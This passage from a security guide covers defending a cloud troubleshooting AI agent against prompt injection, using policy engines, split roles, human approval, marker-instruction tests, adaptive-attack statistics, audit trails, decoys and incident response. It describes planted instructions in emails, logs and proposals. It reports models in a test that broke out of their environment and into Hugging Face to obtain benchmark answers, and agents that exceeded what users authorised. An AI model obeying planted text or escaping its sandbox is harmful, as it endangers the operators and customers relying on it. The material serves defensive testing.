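The two keys exist only on AWS. On Azure or Google Cloud, a company can give the agent its own identity with fewer permissions. On any cloud, this protects better than the keys because it doesn't depend on the route a request takes.

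### A check on every tool call

IAM checks requests to the cloud, but an agent also sends messages, opens proposals and calls outside services. A policy engine, a program between the agent and its tools, can check all of these calls. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses a list of rules, each naming a tool and the inputs it may receive, and blocks any call that no rule allows. No model takes part in this check, so persuasive text can't influence it.

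A fixed list of allowed calls would be too broad for some tasks and too narrow for others. In Progent, a model therefore writes the first list from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be met, compares each proposed list with the current one. Progent adopts the new list automatically only if it allows nothing the current one blocks. Any other change needs approval.

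In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. Adding the tools for this expands the list and so needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model that maintains the list, the solver detects that sending email would be a new permission, and an approver can refuse it.

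Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two public collections of prompt injection attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial list and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

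These results are encouraging, but a cloud agent is harder to protect in several ways:

- **Sensitive reads.** On AgentDojo, the researchers always allowed non-sensitive tools that only read. The fictional company would need stricter rules for reads such as IAM queries.
- **Dishonest users.** Progent assumes that the user is honest. If a trainee asks for the deployment role's permissions, a model could write a list that allows exactly that. Progent also accepts fixed rules that a model's list can't override, and the company should base these on who is asking.
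- **Attacks within the task.** A planted explanation in a log can still lead to a harmful proposal if the task allows proposals. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers.

By default, Progent sends the agent the reason it blocked a call. The company should replace this explanation with the same short refusal every time. The engine will sometimes block legitimate work, and someone has to maintain the fixed rules.

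### Separate readers and actuators

Splitting the job between agents limits what an attacker gains by taking over one of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest distinct roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (an agent that makes changes). No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and any authority that one agent passes to another should expire.

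Splitting the work between two agents makes it clumsier, because the reading agent might leave out a detail that the second agent needs, and engineers have to maintain the form that connects them. Shi and colleagues tested a team of seven agents and found that it completed slightly fewer tasks than single agents did, but attacks on it also succeeded slightly less often. The split adds little protection if the agents share a machine and credentials.

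The agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions. Agents built on the same model may all be misled by the same false error report, so this check is weaker than it sounds. A fixed rule is better wherever the company can write one.

### Human approval

A person can catch a harmful change that no rule describes, but only by reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the coding agent's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

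Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring a second approval wouldn't fix this, because two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²).

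Auto mode, in which a separate model judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an engineer would about a live database. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.

Auto mode does worse on harder cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. It often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An automatic judge is useful as an extra filter, but it is also a model and can't replace a limit on permissions.

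Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people probably also read one substantial proposal more carefully than their fiftieth command. Suppose the fictional company's engineers ask the agent 20 questions a day and each question takes ten tool calls. Approving every call would mean 200 prompts a day. If one question in five leads to a code proposal, approving only proposals would mean four a day, few enough for an engineer to read properly.

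The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They recommend requiring approval for actions where errors could have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Approval takes time, and overnight there may be nobody awake to give it. The agent can still diagnose a fault and leave its proposed fix for the on-call engineer to review.

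### Should agents do this work at all?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also suggest considering whether it would be safer to use ordinary automation or to drop a low-value process. Taken literally, the limit to non-sensitive tasks rules out the fictional agent, since permission data and audit logs are both sensitive.

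Such caution is reasonable because a company can't take back disclosed data, and the agencies regard current methods for evaluating agents as immature. The benefits are also uncertain. In the AIOpsShield tests, the agent succeeded in only half of its troubleshooting runs even without the defence, although newer models would probably do better.

Refusing to use an agent has drawbacks too. Customers can't pay while a payment service is down, and an engineer who investigates by hand usually has far broader access than the agent needs. The agencies' own guidance describes human approval and just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. Organisations would hardly need these measures if they gave agents only low-risk work.

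The risk of a task depends largely on the access that comes with it. Finding out why a payment failed is much riskier for an agent that can read every log and policy than for one that receives an error code and may ask whether one role has one permission. The fictional company can reasonably run the second kind of agent, starting with a single application and adding others as it gains experience, which fits the agencies' advice to deploy in phases. An operator of hospital systems or a power grid has more to lose from one mistake and would do better to follow the advice literally.

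### The fictional agent's final grant

Combining these controls with the limits on each kind of tool gives the following grant.

| Ability | What remains | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | A separate reader sees one application's log for the hours an engineer selects, with outsiders' text hidden | A session policy that a program outside the model attaches |
| See recent changes | A short list for the failing service | A program that reads the audit log and prepares the list |
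| Query IAM | Yes-or-no answers about nine roles, at most ten a day for each requester | An intermediary that holds the IAM credential and checks who is asking |
| Propose code | Opening proposals in a repository without identity files | A narrow repository token, and an engineer's approval before the trial plan and again before the apply |
| Fetch web pages | Nothing; a separate research session receives error codes from a fixed list | A network allowlist |
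| Start functions, run code, pass roles, change permissions or logging, read alert rules | Nothing | The agent's permission boundary and an organisation-wide denial |

A policy engine checks every call against this list and refuses any that aren't on it. The company gives the deployment role its own boundary and removes the reporting role's leftover permission to replace the backup program's code.

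Suppose payments fail between two and four o'clock. An engineer selects the payment service and those two hours, and the reader returns the code for a refused request. The troubleshooting agent checks through the intermediary whether the payment role may write to its queue and gets back "refused". The agent reports this but can't fix it, because the role's policy is in the identity repository. The engineer opens that policy, sees that a recent edit removed the permission and restores it. The original agent would have found the edit and drafted the fix itself, so the restrictions add perhaps ten minutes to the engineer's work.

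A trainee who asks the restricted agent about the deployment role gets the same refusal as for a role that doesn't exist. Text that a stranger plants in the payment log doesn't reach the reader if the company has found the field it arrives in. An attacker who takes over the server behind the proposal tool can still steal its token, read the application code and open proposals until the token expires. Issuing a new token for each task would give the attacker less time, but the engineers who approve proposals would still have to notice a harmful one.

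## Testing the restrictions and watching the agent in use

The fictional agent's final grant depends on about ten separate controls, and a typo in one policy could leave a route open to an attacker. The company should test them all before engineers start using the agent. Tests can't cover every attack, so the company also needs records, alerts and a plan for shutting the agent down.

### A sealed copy

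The security team tests in a separate AWS account built from the same infrastructure code, with the same twelve roles and invented customer data. The account should be a member account so that the organisation-wide denials apply to it. The owner of the live environment agrees in writing what the testers may do and when. The test agent has the same model version, prompt and tools as the live one, and is given realistic tasks, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

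The copy should have no connection to the live account or the internet, apart from the address of the agent's model. A server inside it can stand in for an outside website. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how OpenAI tested several models on a hacking benchmark with the usual safeguards off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to help them reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the benchmark's solution. A troubleshooting agent with its safeguards on is much less likely to do this, but sealing the copy also keeps a tester's mistake from affecting customers.

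### Permissions first, without the model

A short program, with no model involved, uses each of the agent's credentials to try every action the grant forbids. It also tries the permitted actions, since an expired credential would fail every request and seem safe. To test the reader's log credentials, for example, the program issues one for each of the nine applications and tries each credential on all nine logs. Exactly 9 of the 81 requests should succeed.

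Testers can start with the same kind of simulation that the intermediary runs. It sends no real request, so even deletions are safe to try, and it can include the permission boundary and the organisation-wide denials, according to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*. Two details in AWS's *How to simulate policies* matter for reading the results:

- **False refusals.** If a policy depends on a condition, such as the caller's network address, and the tester leaves that value out, the simulation reports a refusal. The real request might succeed.
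- **Single points of failure.** A tester can exclude the boundary and run the simulation again. If the action is now allowed, the boundary was the only control blocking it. The fictional agent should still be unable to pass a role when either the boundary or the organisation-wide denial is missing.

A simulation covers only the requests a tester thinks of. IAM Access Analyzer can instead check that a policy never grants any action on a given list, as AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains. AWS (2024) says this assurance is "backed by mathematical proof". However, the proof concerns only the policy's text, and a correct policy doesn't restrict the agent if it is attached to the wrong role.

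The testers therefore repeat the requests for real in the copy. AWS recommends a live check because the simulator leaves out resource control policies and its results can differ from live ones when one role assumes another. A program running under its own role would obtain the reader's log credential that way.

IAM doesn't enforce the rest of the grant, so the program tests those controls directly. It sends the intermediary one request naming the deployment role and another naming a role that doesn't exist, and compares the two refusals. It tries to approve a proposal with the repository token. It also tests the filter on name lookups by looking up the name of the stand-in website.

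### Marker instructions

Next, the testers run the agent on ordinary tasks and plant marker instructions in the material it reads, including log fields, files in the code repository, tool descriptions and the pages the research session reads. A marker instruction asks for something harmless that the task never requires, such as mentioning an invented project name. Each source gets a different marker, so the testers can tell which source's instruction the agent obeyed.

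Testing with harmless planted instructions is safer than using real attacks and can also be more informative. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used unrelated, mostly harmless tool calls as the attacker's goals. They explain that a model may refuse a harmful instruction because it recognises the harm, yet follow a planted instruction that looks innocent.

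For each trial, the testers record whether the agent tried to obey the marker and whether the attempt had any effect. If the agent tried and a control stopped it, the control worked, but the company has learned how much it relies on that control. The testers also run the same tasks without markers, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a security test but be useless to the engineers, and because some models do risky things even when nobody has planted anything.

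### Pass criteria

| Exposure | Requests that must fail every time | What must not happen in the marker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement map | Bulk identity listing; reading any role's policy; an eleventh question to the intermediary in one day | An answer describes an excluded role or a path to the customer database |
| Persistence | Creating users, keys or schedules; passing roles; merging a proposal; starting a trial plan before an engineer approves it | A marker change reaches a live resource in the copy |
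| Detection coverage | Reading alert rules, security findings or the security team's log entries; changing or deleting logs | The agent's answers let a tester work out which of two test actions raised an alert |
| Exfiltration | Contacting or looking up an unlisted site; writing to a test bucket outside the organisation; posting publicly | An invented password planted in a log turns up in an answer, a proposal or the research session |

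The test fails if any request in the middle column succeeds. The testers try these requests with every credential in the company's inventory. For the deployment role, they instead check that the limits set by its own boundary hold and that the role can't remove that boundary.

The persistence test should include the "Fix report delivery" proposal, which hid a stranger's account number in a settings file. The rule on trust policies should stop this proposal before it is applied. A second version, with a harmful change that no rule covers, tests whether the engineers who approve proposals notice the change. Only a few such proposals are practical, so the results are more useful for understanding how the review works than for estimating how often it fails.

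### What a clean result proves

In the marker tests, a clean result is a matter of probability. Suppose the agent fails with the same chance *p* in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

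| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 160 | 1.9% | 85% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |

It takes about 300 clean trials to get the bound below 1%, and even then an attacker who can send a hundred requests to a public website might succeed. The company needs 300 trials for each of the four exposures, because splitting 300 evenly among them would leave 75 each and a bound of about 4% for each. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, it would need about 460 per exposure. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, recommends a formula that lets the user choose the confidence level.

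As in LogJack, repeated trials of one text may count as a single trial, so 60 texts run five times each could leave the bound at 4.9%. (LogJack's own bound for 160 trials is slightly higher than the table's because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

Testers can also invalidate the calculation by repeating a failed test until the agent passes. An agent that fails 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 trials, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. After a failure, the company should fix the cause, write new texts and report every run.

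How carefully testers look for a successful attack matters as much as how many trials they run. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and for how long. A tester who checks only the agent's tool calls would miss a planted password that the agent revealed in its written answer. A marker that the agent stored in memory might have no effect until the next session, so a test that ends sooner could miss it.

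### Attackers who adapt

The bound applies only to texts like the ones in the test. A real attacker can see which texts failed and try different ones, so the next text isn't a random draw from the testers' collection.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, attacked several models in 100 scenarios with an automated attacker that learned from each failure. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, resisted in all 100 scenarios when any of three weaker models ran the attack, with up to 150 attempts per scenario. From those results alone, a tester would have calculated an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Google had switched off the defences it normally puts around its models, so the rates for its products may be lower. The three open-weight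 models in the study resisted almost none of the attacks when the attacker had the full number of attempts.

The attacks also worked better when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to a weaker attacker, for example, fell from 100% to 92%. The company should therefore keep the agent's reasoning out of the answers users see, but let its own testers read it to make the test harder.

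A low success rate can also come from weak attack texts. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attack texts succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter would have looked nearly perfect. Texts adapted to each defence succeeded at a meaningful rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones. A company comparing filters should first run its attack texts with no filter.

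Controls outside the model have done better, although the evidence is thinner. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups for protecting secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it. Such a filter suits a password, which has an exact form, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises a description of the entitlement map.

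*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested the policy engine Progent on a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack used a single template on a weak model, so a more determined attacker might do better.

When IAM denies an action, that is stronger evidence than a model's refusal because the planted text doesn't affect IAM's decision. One denial therefore covers wordings nobody has tried, and a stronger attacking model would get the same result. The evidence holds only while the policies stay the same, and only for the routes the testers found. It doesn't cover misuse of permitted actions. The fictional agent is allowed to open proposals and write answers, so the company depends on the marker tests, the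 pipeline's rules and its engineers to prevent misuse of those actions.

### Records that connect a call to a person

Once engineers start using the agent, the company must be able to trace any call in the cloud's audit log to a request. AWS's *Agentic security*, which introduces the guidance AWS wrote with the SANS Institute, calls for a traceable chain of authorisation behind every action.

At the fictional company, the program that issues credentials can create this chain. When an engineer starts a task, the program assigns the task a random number and stores the number with the engineer's name, the agent's version and the question. The program then uses the number as the session name when it assumes a role, and AWS records the session name with each call. The tool servers record the same number with the inputs and results of each tool call. Where the agent uses AWS's own MCP servers,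 the condition keys that mark agent requests also help.

The number also makes it possible to raise an alert when a call appears under the agent's role with no matching task, or after its task has finished. Such a call may mean that someone is using the credentials outside the agent. The agent should not be able to change these records or the cloud's own logs. The SANS and AWS guidance also calls for this, according to Help Net Security.

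### A month of normal behaviour

The security team needs to know how an agent normally behaves to recognise unusual behaviour. The same guidance advises collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Detection tools designed for human users don't help much, because a coding agent that starts many programs at once looks suspicious even when it's working properly.

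At 20 questions a day, the 30-day baseline covers only 600 tasks. By the rule of three, a kind of legitimate request absent from the baseline could still make up as much as 0.5% of tasks, or one every ten days. A rule that suspended the agent whenever it did something new would interrupt legitimate work up to that often for each such kind of request. The team should have a person review new behaviour first and reserve automatic suspension for actions that are never legitimate.

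The agent is also exposed while the team collects the data, and if an attacker is already active during that month, their activity becomes part of the baseline. Starting with one application limits the damage. AWS recommends baselines that adapt as agents change, but an attacker could shift such a baseline by increasing their activity slowly. Also comparing the agent's behaviour with the approved grant would catch this, because the grant changes only when a person changes it.

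### Decoys and alerts

A decoy is an identity or record that no legitimate task touches, so any use of it is suspicious from the first day. The company might create a role with a tempting name and no permissions, a fake customer record, or a key that grants no access but raises an alert when someone tries it. AWS has used a decoy server to observe an attacker's agent.

The alert on the decoy role has to exclude the identity of the nightly program that draws the entitlement map, because that program reads every role. An engineer may stumble on the decoy role and ask about it, so the security team should send a friendly message before starting an investigation. The list of decoys shows what the company monitors, so it belongs in the security team's separate account with the alert rules. A decoy key must never have permissions, even briefly, because an attacker may find it before the team does.

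Some alerts can start a response without a person, and others need judgement.

| Signal | Why it matters here | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Call under the agent's role with no matching task | Someone may have its credentials | Suspend the agent automatically |
| Use of the decoy key | Nobody has a legitimate reason to try it | Suspend every agent that could have read it |
| Attempt to list all identities | The grant doesn't include it | Suspend the task, then a person investigates |
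| Attempt to read alert rules | The grant doesn't include it | Suspend the task, then a person investigates |
| Question about the decoy role | It may be curiosity or reconnaissance | A person asks the requester |
| New kind of request | It may be rare but legitimate work | A person reviews it the same day |

Alerts on listing identities and accessing alert rules should cover failed attempts as well as successful ones. They should also cover every identity in the account except the few that need this access, because an attacker who finds the agent too restricted may try another role.

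### Responding to a compromised agent

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends containing an agent on four layers at once: revoking its credentials and suspending its sessions, blocking outbound traffic, disabling its tools while preserving their state, and restricting access to data while recording more detail. It also recommends circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a limit. A false alarm would do the fictional company little harm, since engineers can investigate faults with their own accounts until someone restores the agent.

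Stopping the agent's software doesn't cancel its temporary credentials, which keep working until they expire. On AWS, an administrator can add a policy to each role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time. The team must also stop the program that issues credentials, or an attacker could obtain new ones. It must separately revoke the repository token and any keys held by the tool servers, using the inventory to find them. The team should save the agent's memory and session records before anyone clears them.

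Next, investigators list every infrastructure change the agent has proposed since the attack began and check whether anyone merged it. They should start from when the planted text or altered tool first reached the agent, which may be weeks before the first alert. They then need to clean up each harmful change in both the code and the cloud account.

The company should assume that the attacker knows everything the agent read, even if the records show no data leaving. Engineers use the session records to list what the agent read, change any password on that list, and remove any path to sensitive data that the agent's answers revealed. If the agent read a log containing customers' details, the company should tell the people responsible for reporting data breaches.

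The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to test these procedures in advance. In the sealed copy, a tester can trigger one of the alerts and measure how long the old credentials keep working. The program from the permission tests can then retry all its requests with those credentials, and they should all fail, including the ones the grant normally allows. A procedure that begins with finding the right person to call would be too slow against an intruder like the one in the Sysdig case.

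### When to review the grant again

An approval covers only the agent that the company tested, because a new model can behave very differently in the same role. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a single benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that the company didn't choose may also answer some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when a safety filter blocks a request, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. The testers should find out which models can respond and test each one.

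Giving an agent a new tool can affect its vulnerability to attack as much as changing its model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With extra safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was 57.1%.

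| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, model version or prompt | The marker tests and the baseline |
| New tool, or new version of a tool | The inventory, the permission tests, the marker tests and the baseline |
| Agent's role, boundary, or a role it can trigger | The permission tests, and the marker tests if the agent gains access |
| New role, program or schedule elsewhere in the account | The entitlement map, and the permission tests if a new path appears |

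The company can automate part of this with Access Analyzer, which can compare a policy with its previous version and report whether the new one grants additional access. The pipeline can then hold a change to the agent's role until a reviewer has seen it. Because the check covers only one policy at a time, the pipeline should run it on the other roles' policies too.

Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a marker test can also go out of date just because attackers' models improve, even if the agent stays the same. Repeating the tests every few months, with new texts and the strongest attacking model the company can use, would show whether the agent is still as resistant as it was at approval.
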